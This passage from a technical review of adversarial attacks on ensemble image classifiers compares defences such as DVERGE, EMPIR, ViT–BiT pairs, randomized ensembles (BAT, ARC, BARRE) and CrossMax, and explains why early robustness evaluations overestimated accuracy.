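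Voting was also slightly worse against a weaker attacker. *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (2024) found that replacing averaged probabilities with a majority vote lowered average robustness by 2% with three members and 1% with seven. Neither result shows the exponential gain from voting that Hsu and colleagues proved for members that fail independently.

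### Larger budgets and adversarial training

A budget of 0.01 is about 2.5/255, less than a third of the usual 8/255. Yu, Gao and Xu found that most of the ensembles had an accuracy at or near zero at a budget of 0.02. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, most had fallen that low by 0.01. The high score of eight-member DVERGE is therefore weak evidence of robustness at the usual budget, where Yang and colleagues' own attack had reduced its accuracy to about 11%.

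Only the ensembles that combined DVERGE with adversarial training had substantial accuracy at 0.03. When their members' probabilities were averaged, accuracy under MORA was 42.7% with three members, 40.8% with five and 39.4% with eight. AutoAttack's results were within 0.1 points of these, so standard attacks seem to get useful gradients when members are robust on their own. Weaker tests still overestimated accuracy when the members voted. With three voting members, MORA reduced accuracy from an initial 59.1% to 38.2%.

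Yu, Gao and Xu concluded that larger ensembles can harm robustness, but the cause may be how DVERGE trains them rather than their size. DVERGE teaches each member to resist the weaknesses of all the others, and in a larger ensemble this may outweigh the adversarial training. Consistent with this, clean accuracy rose from 83.8% to 86.7% as the ensemble grew, and Yang and colleagues found that halving the weight of the DVERGE terms made an eight-member ensemble more robust to large perturbations. Removing members at random from a trained ensemble of eight would separate the effect of size from that of training.

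### What the TRS scores can't settle

The original TRS ensemble of three kept 50.5% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.01, while Yu, Gao and Xu's version kept 7.6% under MORA. The two ensembles were very different, so the lower figure does not refute the original result. The retrained ensemble had a clean accuracy of only 70.0%, compared with 86.7% for the original, and plain PGD already reduced it to 14.0%. Most of the gap between the two results therefore comes from the retraining rather than the stronger attack. AutoAttack and MORA differed by less than one point on all three TRS ensembles with averaged probabilities, so there is no sign that reweighting exposes a special weakness in TRS. Finding out whether the original networks resist MORA would require testing them with it.

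### Ensemble evaluations in 2025 and 2026

No independent group seems to have repeated the comparison of the four defences in 2025 or 2026. The 2025 analysis by Yu and colleagues cites MORA as evidence that standard attacks overstate the robustness of ensembles, but its own experiments are on single networks. Researchers still build on the defences. *Two is Better than One* (2025) trains compressed ensembles with the ADP, GAL and DVERGE losses, and *Learning from Peers* (2025) presents its ensemble training as part of the same line of work.

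Newer defences often come with better tests than the early ones did, but the tests have gaps. *Divided We Fall* (2025) combines several expert networks using a gating network that decides how much each expert counts. Its attacks differentiate through all the experts and the gating network, as a white-box attack should. The paper also argues that gradient masking is unlikely because accuracy falls steadily as the attack's budget and number of steps grow. This check can detect an attack that gets no gradient, but it can't rule out one that improves steadily while the experts' gradients partly cancel.

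In *CEAR*, Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) deliberately obscure the gradients by training each member with a different amount of random noise and adding more noise when the ensemble classifies an image. They acknowledge that obscured gradients can give a false sense of security, so they add randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and uses the results to calculate an L2 distance within which the answer should not change. This distance is certified with a stated statistical confidence and doesn't depend on the strength of any attack, so a MORA-style re-test could lower the ensemble's measured accuracy under attack but not its certified accuracy.

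For defences without such a certificate, *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting accuracy over a range of budgets, because the more accurate of two defences at one budget can be the less accurate at another. In its tests, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking when the L2 budget differed from the standard one. The order also changed in Yang and colleagues' five-member ensembles, where DVERGE combined with adversarial training was more accurate than adversarial training alone at ε = 0.01 but less accurate at 0.03.

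## Members of different design: low-precision networks and transformer–CNN pairs

ADP, GAL, TRS and DVERGE all start with members of the same design and use training to make them differ. A defender can instead choose members that differ in design, for instance in numerical precision or architecture. Such an ensemble does not need a diversity penalty, which might distort the gradients. But some designs include steps with no useful gradient, and these can hide adversarial examples from gradient attacks just as well.

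### Networks that round their numbers

Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran (2020), in *EMPIR*, proposed a majority vote between one ordinary network and two low-precision ones. An ordinary network uses 32 bits for each number. A low-precision network rounds (quantizes) its weights and its activations, the outputs of its layers, to a few bits. For a number x between 0 and 1, rounding to k bits gives

Q(x) = round( (2ᵏ − 1) · x ) / (2ᵏ − 1)

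With two bits, the only possible values are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. An activation of 0.40 becomes 1/3, and it remains 1/3 if an attacker raises it to 0.45. But a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the output from 1/3 to 2/3. Weights can be negative, so the network squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1, rounds them, and stretches the result to the range from −1 to 1.

Earlier researchers had found that low-precision networks often resist attacks better than ordinary ones but make more mistakes on clean images. Sen and colleagues therefore combined one ordinary network, to preserve clean accuracy, with two low-precision networks, to add robustness. Because low-precision networks use less memory and computation, the whole ensemble needed less than 25% more of each than one ordinary network. Three ordinary networks would need three times as much.

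Q is a step function, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and its true gradient is useful for neither attacks nor training. The usual remedy for both is to round in the forward pass but treat rounding as having a slope of 1 in the backward pass. BPDA applies the same idea to any non-differentiable step. A defender who trains a low-precision network by gradient descent has therefore already found a substitute gradient that an attacker can use.

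The choice of substitute for the missing slope can greatly change an attack's success rate. In *Attacking the Spike*, Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) tested seven substitutes on the same spiking network, a type of network whose neurons output only 0 or 1 at each time step, which amounts to one-bit activations. They attacked it on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, always leaving the forward pass unchanged. The success rate of a self-tuning PGD ranged from 17.4% to 94.6%, depending on the substitute. Earlier work had found that spiking networks train well with many different substitutes, so successful training doesn't show that a substitute is good enough for an attack.

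### Odd results in the first tests

Sen and colleagues attacked EMPIR with a substitute gradient. The table gives the accuracies they reported on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The last three attacks had a budget of 0.1, about three times the usual budget, and BIM and PGD took 40 steps of 0.01.

| Attack | One ordinary network | EMPIR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.54 | 72.56 |
| C&W, 50 steps | 13.38 | 48.51 |
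| FGSM | 10.28 | 20.45 |
| BIM | 11.97 | 24.59 |
| PGD | 10.69 | 13.55 |

The paper's main result for CIFAR-10 is an average gain of 15.2 percentage points across the four attacks. More than half of that gain comes from C&W, which has no fixed perturbation budget and, given enough steps, should fool the network on almost every image. C&W still left 48.51% of images correctly classified, which suggests that 50 steps were far too few. The gain under PGD was less than three points.

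Two other results suggest that the attacks were failing. One step of FGSM did more damage to EMPIR than 40 steps of BIM at the same budget, although an iterated attack should always do at least as much damage as a one-step attack. The ordinary, undefended network also kept more than 10% accuracy at a budget where a good attack should leave almost none.

The way the attack combined the gradients may have contributed. A vote has no gradient, so Sen and colleagues averaged the gradients of only the members that voted for the winning class. Suppose all three members are right and the attack then fools one. That member drops out of the average, so the next step is computed without its gradient and may make it right again while fooling another.

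### Why an imperfect objective was enough

Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the rounding masked the gradients, but the released code already contained a reasonable substitute, so they tried the simplest objective they could think of, the cross-entropy loss of the members' averaged probabilities. This is the attack on three voting networks mentioned earlier. With 100 steps of PGD, it left EMPIR with 1.5% accuracy at ε = 0.031. Every perturbation allowed at 0.031 is also allowed at 0.1, so the accuracy at the original budget is also at most 1.5%, not 13.5%. The re-test changed both the objective and the number of steps, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

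Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher loss always means a stronger attack. A loss based on the members' average probability is not consistent. Suppose there are two classes, and an attacker can choose between two perturbations. With the first, the three members give the correct class probabilities of 0, 0.6 and 0.6, which average 0.40. With the second, they give it 1, 0.45 and 0.45, which average 0.63. An attacker trying to lower the average would choose the first perturbation, but only the second changes the majority vote, because it fools two members instead of one.

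The mismatch disappears if the attack can push the average low enough. With two classes, a member that is still right gives the correct class a probability of at least 1/2. If two of the three members are right, the average is at least 1/3, so any perturbation that takes it below 1/3 makes the vote wrong. With ten classes, a member can rank the correct class first with a probability of only 1/10, but an average below 1/30 still guarantees that all three members are wrong. PGD keeps raising the loss after the average first favours a wrong class, and a loss above log 30, or about 3.4, is enough for this guarantee.

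An inconsistent objective therefore weakens the attack mainly when the budget forces the attacker to choose which members to fool. EMPIR's members had no adversarial training, and at ε = 0.031 the attack could evidently fool at least two of them on nearly every image. MORA's larger gains on some voting ensembles suggest that the choice of objective matters more when members are harder to fool together. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether a consistent loss would remove the last 1.5% of accuracy, and whether one of EMPIR's members is harder to fool than the others.

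### Transfer between architectures

Low-precision networks have the same layout as the ordinary member, but a vision transformer and a convolutional neural network (CNN) differ much more. A CNN passes small filters over the image, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. A transformer cuts the image into square patches and, from the first layer, combines each patch with information from all the others using attention, a set of weights computed for each image.

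*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and van Dijk, 2021) tested transformers, ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer models (BiT), which are large CNNs pretrained on a much larger set of photographs. None was robust alone, and a self-tuning PGD attack reduced all eight CIFAR-10 networks to 0% accuracy at ε = 0.031.

They then measured transfer on 1,000 images that both networks in a pair classified correctly, using the most successful of FGSM, PGD and MIM. The table shows the percentage of examples computed on each row's network that fooled each column's network. Where the row and column networks are the same, the examples came from a separately trained copy.

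| Computed on | Transformer (ViT-L-16) | BiT-101x3 | ResNet-164 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (ViT-L-16) | 89.6 | 44.7 | 14.8 |
| BiT-101x3 | 13.7 | 100.0 | 9.3 |
| ResNet-164 | 5.0 | 11.2 | 85.7 |

Transfer between the transformer and the other two networks is low, but architecture doesn't fully explain this. BiT and the ResNet are both CNNs, yet fewer examples transfer between them than from the transformer to BiT. The transformer and BiT were both trained on the same large collection of photographs, and the ResNet was not. Xu and colleagues suggest that BiT's earlier training and unusual image size explain why its examples rarely transfer to spiking networks, and the same explanation may apply here.

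The transformer's examples also fool BiT three times as often as BiT's examples fool the transformer. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) likewise finds that examples transfer better from transformers to CNNs than the other way around, and relates this to transformers relying less on high-frequency patterns, the fine detail in an image.

Two 2021 papers suggest that low transfer may be due to weak attacks rather than the networks themselves. *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021) found that attacks transfer much more often when they treat the output of every transformer block as a classifier and attack all of them together. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) improved transfer by ignoring the gradients through the attention weights and changing only some of the patches at each step. It concluded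 that transformers and CNNs may differ less than they seem to. A low transfer rate can therefore overstate the pair's resistance even to transfer attacks, since a better attack can raise the rate.

### A mixed pair against black-box attacks

Mahmood and colleagues combined the transformer with BiT into an ensemble that picks one of the two at random for each input. Its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 98.2%. They tested it against a white-box attack and against attackers who couldn't see the weights.

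One attacker could obtain the predicted class of up to 10,000 altered versions of each image, and used these predictions to search for an error. Under this attack, the pair's accuracy was higher than a single network's by 66.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet. The difference in architecture may not explain all of this gain, because the search relies on consistent predictions, and a pair that picks a member at random can classify the same image differently the second time.

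The other attacker labelled the whole training set by querying the pair, trained a substitute transformer on those labels and attacked the substitute. The pair kept 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 26.2 points more than a single network. The ADP ensemble had often done worse than a single network against a similar attacker, so the mixed pair was an improvement against attackers of this kind.

### The Self-Attention Gradient Attack

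For the white-box test, Mahmood and colleagues designed the Self-Attention Gradient Attack (SAGA), which searches for one perturbation that fools both members. It starts from the original image and takes the same kind of steps as PGD, but follows the sign of a blended gradient.

For one CNN with loss L_C and one transformer with loss L_T, the blended gradient is

G = α_C · ∇L_C + α_T · φ ⊙ ∇L_T

The attacker chooses the weights α_C and α_T, and ⊙ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. The attention map φ estimates how much each part of the image influences the transformer:

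φ = [ (½W₁ + ½I) · (½W₂ + ½I) · … ] ⊙ x

Wₗ contains the attention weights of layer l, averaged over its heads. The identity matrix I represents the skip connections, which carry each patch forward unchanged, and multiplying across layers traces each patch's influence through the network.

Attention weights and pixel values are never negative, so φ can't reverse the sign of any entry in the transformer's gradient. If the transformer were the only member, φ would leave the direction of each step unchanged, except where φ is zero. In the blend, φ adjusts the transformer's influence relative to the CNN's at each pixel. The published comparisons don't show how much φ helps on its own, because the simpler attack on both members omitted the tuned weights as well as the attention map.

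The weights matter. The table shows each member's percentage accuracy under SAGA. The pair's score is the average of its members' accuracies, because it picks either member with equal probability. The ImageNet pair used a larger BiT model and a budget of 0.062.

| Images | α_T | α_C | Transformer | BiT | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 94.9 | 0.1 | 47.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 27.3 | 24.7 | 26.0 |
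| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 56.7 | 0.2 | 28.5 |
| ImageNet | 0.99 | 0.01 | 13.3 | 12.0 | 12.7 |

With equal weights, SAGA fooled BiT on almost every CIFAR-10 image but hardly ever fooled the transformer. BiT's term evidently had much larger entries, and the sign of the sum at each pixel is the sign of the term with the larger magnitude. Balancing the two terms required weighting the transformer's 5,000 times as heavily. An evaluator who added the gradients without weighting them would have reported 47.5% accuracy instead of 26.0%.

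On CIFAR-100, tuned weights left the pair with 15.6% accuracy. For ImageNet, the main text reports an attack success rate of 91.8%, or 8.2% accuracy, while the supplement gives the 12.7% accuracy shown in the table. Even the accuracies measured with tuned weights may be too high. Mahmood and colleagues used the same settings for SAGA as for their other attacks, and their PGD attack on CIFAR-10 took 20 steps of 0.00155. The steps add up to exactly ε, the same limit on total movement that weakened the first tests of ADP.

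### Low transfer and joint attack on the same pair

For the ImageNet pair, a transfer test can badly overestimate white-box robustness. Examples computed on the transformer fooled BiT 26.3% of the time, and examples computed on BiT fooled the transformer 13.5% of the time. An attack on the transformer alone fools it on every image, so Mahmood and colleagues calculate that a defender might expect the random pair to fail 63.15% of the time and keep 36.85% accuracy. Under SAGA, the pair's accuracy was at most 12.7%.

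Under SAGA, the transformer classified 13.3% of the images correctly and BiT 12.0%. Even if these were all different images, both members were wrong on the other 74.7%. Perturbations that fool both members therefore existed for about three quarters of the images, but attacking only one member found them for about a quarter at most.

On CIFAR-10 the evidence is less clear. The same calculation shows that SAGA fooled both members on at least 48.0% of the images, only slightly more than the 44.7% that transferred from the transformer to BiT. From that transfer rate, a defender would estimate about 28% accuracy, close to the measured 26.0%. Either this pair is harder to fool jointly, or SAGA was too weak to show otherwise.

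Tests by Xu and colleagues suggest that SAGA can be much weaker than the strongest possible attack on mixed pairs with spiking members. Their own attack adjusts each member's weight for each pixel at every step, and tries several substitute gradients for a spiking member. They counted an attack as successful only if both members were wrong, a strict standard for the attacker. The table gives percentage success rates on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031.

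| Pair | Best attack on one member | SAGA, equal weights | Xu and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer and spiking ResNet | 12.5 | 23.9 | 96.8 |
| CNN (VGG-16) and spiking ResNet | 18.5 | 26.6 | 90.4 |
| CNN (VGG-16) and its spiking conversion | 90.7 | 87.6 | 90.7 |

In the last row, the spiking network started from the CNN's weights. An attack on one member usually fooled both, even though their neurons work quite differently. Members with different designs can still have the same weaknesses, and here the shared weights seem to have mattered more than the difference in neurons.

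In the first two rows, transfer was low, but nearly every image still had a perturbation that fooled both members. The comparison is unfair to SAGA because equal weights were already known to work badly. A joint attack also doesn't need to be so elaborate. On the CNN and spiking ResNet, an older method that combines both members' gradients with fixed weights, and adds momentum and random image transformations, succeeded 86.6% of the time, about four percentage points less than the new attack.

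## Ensembles that pick a member at random

Mahmood and colleagues' transformer–BiT pair classifies each input with one randomly chosen member. Such an ensemble takes no more compute to run than a single member. It is also harder to attack, because the attacker must choose the perturbation before the ensemble draws a member.

Suppose that member i answers with probability αᵢ and that the attacker knows these probabilities. For an image x with perturbation δ, the expected accuracy is

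A(δ) = α₁·r₁(x + δ) + … + α_M·r_M(x + δ)

where rᵢ is 1 if member i classifies the perturbed image correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker looks for the δ within the budget that makes A smallest. Robust accuracy is the average of these smallest values over the test images, so an image can count as half right.

### Why a random choice could help

Suppose an image is a single number, 0, which the attacker can move anywhere between −1 and 1. Member A is wrong above 0.8 and member B is wrong below −0.8. The attacker can fool either member alone, but no perturbation fools both, so an ensemble that picks each with equal probability is right at least half the time. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) uses a similar example to motivate randomness. The figure of one half assumes a single attempt, and an attacker who can submit the same altered image three times has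 an 87.5% chance of causing at least one error.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* that, with two classes, for any randomised classifier, some deterministic classifier matches or beats it. For two equally likely members, one fixed rule answers "cat" if either member does, and another answers "cat" only if both do. If the attacker can fool each member on an image but never both at once, one rule is safe on that image and the other is not, so their average accuracy under attack is 50%, the same as for the random choice. The average of the two rules also matches the random choice on every other image, so at least one rule must do as well over the whole test set.

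This argument fails with three classes. Suppose an attacker has pictures of a dog, a cat and a frog, and can turn any two of them into the same image, but not all three. A deterministic classifier gives one answer to each shared image, so it can be robust on at most one of the three pictures. Suppose also that member A answers "dog" on the dog–cat image, "cat" on the cat–frog image and "frog" on the frog–dog image, while member B gives the other answer each time. Each member alone has a robust accuracy of zero, but a random choice between them is right half the time on every picture. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) studies the multiclass problem with graph theory and concludes that randomness can matter greatly there.

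### A game between attacker and defender

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) make the best-known case for randomised ensembles in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They treat robustness as a game in which the defender chooses a classifier and the attacker chooses a perturbation for every image. The attacker's score is the error rate minus λ times a penalty, which is either the share of images altered or the average size of the perturbations.

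For any λ between 0 and 1, they prove that the game has no equilibrium in fixed choices. The best attack moves only images close enough to the decision boundary to cross it. The defender can then do better by changing the answers where those images land, which gives the attacker a reason to change the attack.

They also prove that, for any deterministic classifier, a random mixture can do better. The mixture combines the original classifier with a second one that best resists the optimal attack on the first, and uses the original with a probability above both λ and 1 − λ. If the attacker's penalty for altering an image is tiny, say λ = 0.01, the guarantee applies only when the mixture uses the original classifier more than 99% of the time. The theorem doesn't conflict with the argument from two fixed rules, which concerns an attacker who faces no penalty for perturbations within the budget.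 Robust accuracy, the usual score, also assumes such an attacker.

Pinot and colleagues turned the theorem into a training method, boosted adversarial training (BAT). They adversarially trained one network, computed adversarial examples against it, and trained a second network normally on those examples. The ensemble used the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10.

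| Attack | Budget | One adversarially trained network | BAT pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83 | 80 |
| PGD | 0.031 (L∞) | 42 | 55 |
| C&W | 0.4 (L2) | 60 | 60 |
| C&W | 0.6 (L2) | 47 | 57 |
| C&W | 0.8 (L2) | 35 | 53 |

The attacks ran for 100 steps and used the exact expectation over both members, so random gradients were not the problem. But the results are too high. Suppose an attacker attacks only the first network. If that network is as robust as the single network in the table, PGD leaves the pair with at most 0.8 × 42 + 0.2 × 100 = 53.6%, even if the second network is always right. For C&W at 0.8, the same calculation gives at most 48%. The published figures are 55% and 53%, so attacking both networks worked less well than attacking only the first would have.

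### Why the expected loss misleads

In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Hassan Dbouk and Naresh Shanbhag trace the problem to the attack's objective. For linear members, the gradient of the expected loss is a weighted sum of the members' gradients. PGD on this loss therefore in effect attacks a single linear classifier that may not resemble any member. In their extreme example, two members have opposite gradients and equal margins. The sum is zero, so PGD never moves, although a step in either direction would fool one member.

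A random start would usually escape that trap, but it can't fix the failure in a less extreme example. Suppose two equally likely linear members have orthogonal gradients of length 1, and each has a margin of 1. An attacker with an L2 budget of 1.2 can fool either member, which takes a perturbation of length 1, but not both, which takes √2, or about 1.41.

| Perturbation | Margin of A | Margin of B | Expected loss | Expected accuracy |
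|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 100% |
| Along the summed gradient | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 100% |
| Along A's gradient | −0.2 | 1 | 0.56 | 50% |

The perturbation with the highest expected loss fools neither member. The loss is not consistent, in the sense that Tramèr and colleagues used for EMPIR, and searching more thoroughly for its maximum makes the attack worse.

### The ARC attack

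Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack called ARC (attacking randomised ensembles of classifiers), which deals with the members one at a time. For linear members it works as follows:

1. Start with no perturbation and take the members in order of probability, the most likely first.
2. Find the shortest route to the current member's decision boundary.
3. Add a step along this route to the perturbation and rescale the result to length ε. If the boundary is within the budget, ARC makes the step long enough to fool this member, whatever the earlier steps were.
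4. Keep the new perturbation unless it raises the expected accuracy. Then go on to the next member.

With neural networks, ARC treats each member as linear around the current image and aims for the nearest boundary with another class. It repeats the whole pass (20 times on CIFAR-10). The check in the last step uses the members' actual decisions, so a higher loss alone can't change its result.

If all the members are linear and classify the clean image correctly, ARC is certain to fool at least one of them whenever the budget makes that possible. In the example above, it lowers the ensemble's expected accuracy to 50%, the lowest possible at that budget.

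The table compares the two attacks on BAT pairs for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The figures are robust accuracy in per cent, and the column for single networks uses ordinary PGD.

| Network design | One adversarially trained network | BAT pair, PGD on expected loss | BAT pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.2 | 59.3 | 44.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7 | 61.6 | 47.4 |
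| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9 | 63.9 | 48.7 |

In every row, the pair appears far more robust than the single network under PGD and less robust under ARC. The comparison slightly exaggerates the pair's disadvantage, because ARC is also a little stronger than PGD against one network. ARC reduced the single ResNet-20's accuracy to 42.4%, so the pair was about 1.7 percentage points worse rather than five.

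The result is due to the second member, which resisted examples computed on the first member very well but fell to zero accuracy when PGD targeted it directly. Under ARC, the best policy was never to use it. Dbouk and Shanbhag also confirmed, as expected from the arithmetic, that attacking only the first member does more damage than PGD on the expected loss when the ensemble picks that member at least 80% of the time.

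Extra random starts did not make PGD more effective. When PGD kept the highest-loss result of ten starts, the ResNet-20 pair had 63.0% accuracy, slightly more than the 61.1% without the extra starts. Repeated starts had lowered ADP's accuracy because the problem there was PGD's search rather than its objective.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also turned three DVERGE networks into a randomised ensemble with equal probabilities. Each network classified about 87% of the others' adversarial examples correctly, yet ARC reduced the ensemble's expected accuracy to 14.9% at ε = 8/255. PGD on the expected loss reduced it only to 43.4%. At 14.9%, an average of about 2.6 of the three networks misclassify each perturbed input. An attack that could fool only one network per input would leave expected accuracy of at least 66.7%.

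### What ARC misses

ARC can overlook a perturbation that fools several members at once. If the budget in the two-member example rises from 1.2 to 1.5, PGD follows the summed gradient and fools both members. One pass of ARC first fools A, but its step towards fooling B changes the input so much that A classifies it correctly again. Only B is fooled at the end, so the ensemble's accuracy is 50%.

Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025), in *Lattice Climber Attack*, varied the angle between two linear classifiers and likewise found that PGD did better at some angles and ARC at others. Their attack keeps a pool of members that the current perturbation fools. It adds another member only if it can find a perturbation that fools both the new member and the whole pool. To do this, it minimizes the sum of the pool's remaining positive margins, which reaches zero only when every member of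 the pool is wrong.

With linear members and a suitable step size, the attack ends with a set of fooled members that the attacker can't enlarge. A different set might still have a higher total probability, so ARC's accuracies are also upper bounds. Finding the best set is NP-hard even for linear members with two classes, so an efficient attack that always finds it is very unlikely to exist. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) proved a similar result before BAT appeared, and stated that attacking the average of several classifiers could be arbitrarily ineffective.

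### When randomising helps, and by how much

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a random choice between two members helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of images on which the best attack fools each member alone. Let R be the share on which the attacker can fool either member, but never both with the same perturbation. The random choice beats the better member if and only if

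R > |η₁ − η₂|

The best probabilities are then 1/2 each, and the expected error is (η₁ + η₂ − R)/2. If the condition fails, the defender should always use the better member.

This condition is hard for BAT to meet. Its second member always fails, so η₂ is 1, and η₁ was about 0.576 for ResNet-20 under ARC. R would therefore have to exceed 0.424, which means that on nearly three quarters of the images where the first member is vulnerable, no perturbation could fool both. The theorem also rules out probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 as a unique optimum. Tuning against PGD had led to roughly these values, a sign that the attack was unreliable.

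If the M members have error rates η₁ ≤ η₂ ≤ … ≤ η_M, the ensemble's expected error is at least the smallest of η₁/1, η₂/2, …, η_M/M and at most η_M, the error rate of the worst member. Averaging logits doesn't guarantee this upper bound.

The lower limit on error is very optimistic in practice. An adversarially trained ResNet-20 kept 42.0% accuracy under ARC at ε = 8/255, an error of 58%. Five equally robust members could in theory reduce the error to 11.6%, raising accuracy to 88.4%. Dbouk and Shanbhag's method, BARRE, trained five members one after another, each on adversarial examples for the randomised ensemble of that member and the earlier ones. It reached 47.4% accuracy. Five networks adversarially trained independently reached 45.8%, so most of the modest gain over a single network did not depend on training the members to differ.

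With four ResNet-20 members, BARRE's randomised ensemble kept 46.4% accuracy and an averaged ensemble trained with MRBoost kept 46.3%, but the randomised ensemble needed only a quarter of the computation for each image.

### Detectors generated at run time

An attacker can list every possible draw from an ensemble with only a handful of members. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this impossible by generating new members for every video frame. It aims to stop printed patches from hiding objects, such as stop signs, from a car's camera. A generator network turns random noise into small changes to the weights of a pretrained object detector. The same noise determines how each new detector's input is shuffled within blocks of 4 × 4 pixels. In its continuous mode, AdROD runs ten such detectors and merges their results with those of the original, so it randomizes the whole ensemble instead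 of picking one member at random.

The strongest attacker that Wu and colleagues tested knows the whole system, including the generator and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise drawn for each frame. To attack through the generator, the attacker samples substitute detectors at each step and improves the patch against their average loss and that of the original detector. The table shows how often the patch hid a stop sign, in per cent.

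| What the attacker uses | Substitute detectors | Undefended detector | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector only | 0 | 72.8 | 19.5 |
| Generator | 2 | 62.1 | 25.7 |
| Generator | 10 | 22.2 | 15.3 |
| Generator and past detectors | 2 | 62.8 | 24.5 |
| Generator and past detectors | 10 | 23.4 | 16.9 |

Access to the generator raised the success rate only from 19.5% to 25.7%. Wu and colleagues conclude that AdROD remains robust to such attackers, but the effect of adding substitutes casts doubt on this. Ten samples estimate the expected loss better than two, and Athalye and colleagues had found that an attack on a few fixed random patterns overfits to them. Using ten substitutes should therefore have strengthened the attack, but it weakened it, even against the undefended detector.

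A patch that hides the sign from more detectors may be harder to find, as Wu and colleagues explain, but an attacker with ten substitutes could still use the patch computed with two, so 15.3% can't be the best that this attacker can do. A second attack, which added the goal of making the detectors agree, did worse than the first. Both attacks average the loss over detectors, the kind of objective that had weakened PGD against BAT. Wu and colleagues did not test an attack that works through the sampled detectors one at a time, as ARC does.

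## Ensemble Everything Everywhere: a disputed defence and its re-test

AdROD creates extra ensemble members by changing a network's weights. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan instead built an ensemble from a single image classifier, by attaching a small classifier to each of many layers and blurring the input with random noise. In *Ensemble everything everywhere* they reported accuracies under AutoAttack that rivalled those of the best adversarially trained networks. A re-test later in 2024 seemed to reduce the defence's accuracy to almost zero, but its code had allowed perturbations larger than the budget. The corrected attack still removed most of the reported accuracy.

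### Members inside one network

The defence first shrinks a CIFAR image, which is 32 pixels wide, to widths of 16, 8 and 4 pixels and scales each copy back up to full size. The network receives the original and the three copies together, as 12 colour channels instead of three. Each version also gets random noise, a random shift of up to 3 pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan compare this to the small, constant movements of the eye. They give the noise strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, three to six times the usual attack budget of 8/255.

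They fine-tuned a ResNet-152 on these stacks, froze it, and trained a linear classifier (a linear probe) on the output of each intermediate layer. These probes are the ensemble's members. They share far more computation than the members of most other ensembles because each layer builds on the layers before it, so a perturbation that disturbs an early layer reaches all the later ones.

The case for treating layers as separate ensemble members is that attacks on some layers transfer poorly to others. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the final classifier of an ordinary fine-tuned ResNet-152 at 8/255, the probes on most earlier layers lost little accuracy, and the probability of the attacker's chosen class rose only in the last few layers. When they attacked individual probes, the layers fell roughly into early, middle and late groups, and attacks on one group mostly failed to fool the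 other two.

These are transfer tests, so they provide little evidence about an attack aimed at several layers at once. Adversarial examples also rarely transferred between DVERGE's members, but a joint attack made three of them misclassify nearly every image.

*Vertical Fusion* (2026) gives related evidence about ordinary mistakes. On 16 datasets, probes on the intermediate layers of a vision transformer correctly classified 18% to 76% of the images that the final layer got wrong. But they corrected fewer of these mistakes where the layers' outputs differed more in direction, and the paper concludes that the corrections do not amount to independent ensemble diversity.

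### The CrossMax rule

An average of the members' logits lets one wildly confident member outweigh the rest. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's alternative, CrossMax, borrows an idea from the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. It has three steps:

1. From each member's logits, subtract that member's highest logit.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any member gives the class.
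3. Score each class by the median over members. For the layers of one network, which differ in quality, use the third-highest score instead.

Suppose an attacker has made member C extremely confident that a dog is a cat. Each cell gives the scores for dog, cat and ship, in that order.

| | Logits | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 5, 3, 0 | 0, −2, −5 | 0, −2, −2 |
| Member B | 4, 3, 1 | 0, −1, −3 | 0, −1, 0 |
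| Member C | 2, 14, 0 | −12, 0, −14 | −12, 0, −11 |
| Mean | 3.7, 6.7, 0.3 | −4, −1, −7.3 | −4, −1, −4.3 |
| Median | 4, 3, 0 | 0, −1, −5 | 0, −1, −2 |

The mean gives "cat" in every column and the median gives "dog", so in this example the median alone is enough to defeat the attacker. The second step raises only the score of "ship", which no member ranks first, so it does not help "dog".

The second step rarely changes the answer. If one member ranks "dog" first and another ranks "cat" first, both classes already have a highest score of zero, so the step subtracts zero from each and can't change which of them wins. If a majority ranks the same class first, that class has a median of zero and no other class can beat it. The step can correct a wrong answer only in the unusual case where no member ranks the right class first and no majority agrees on another.

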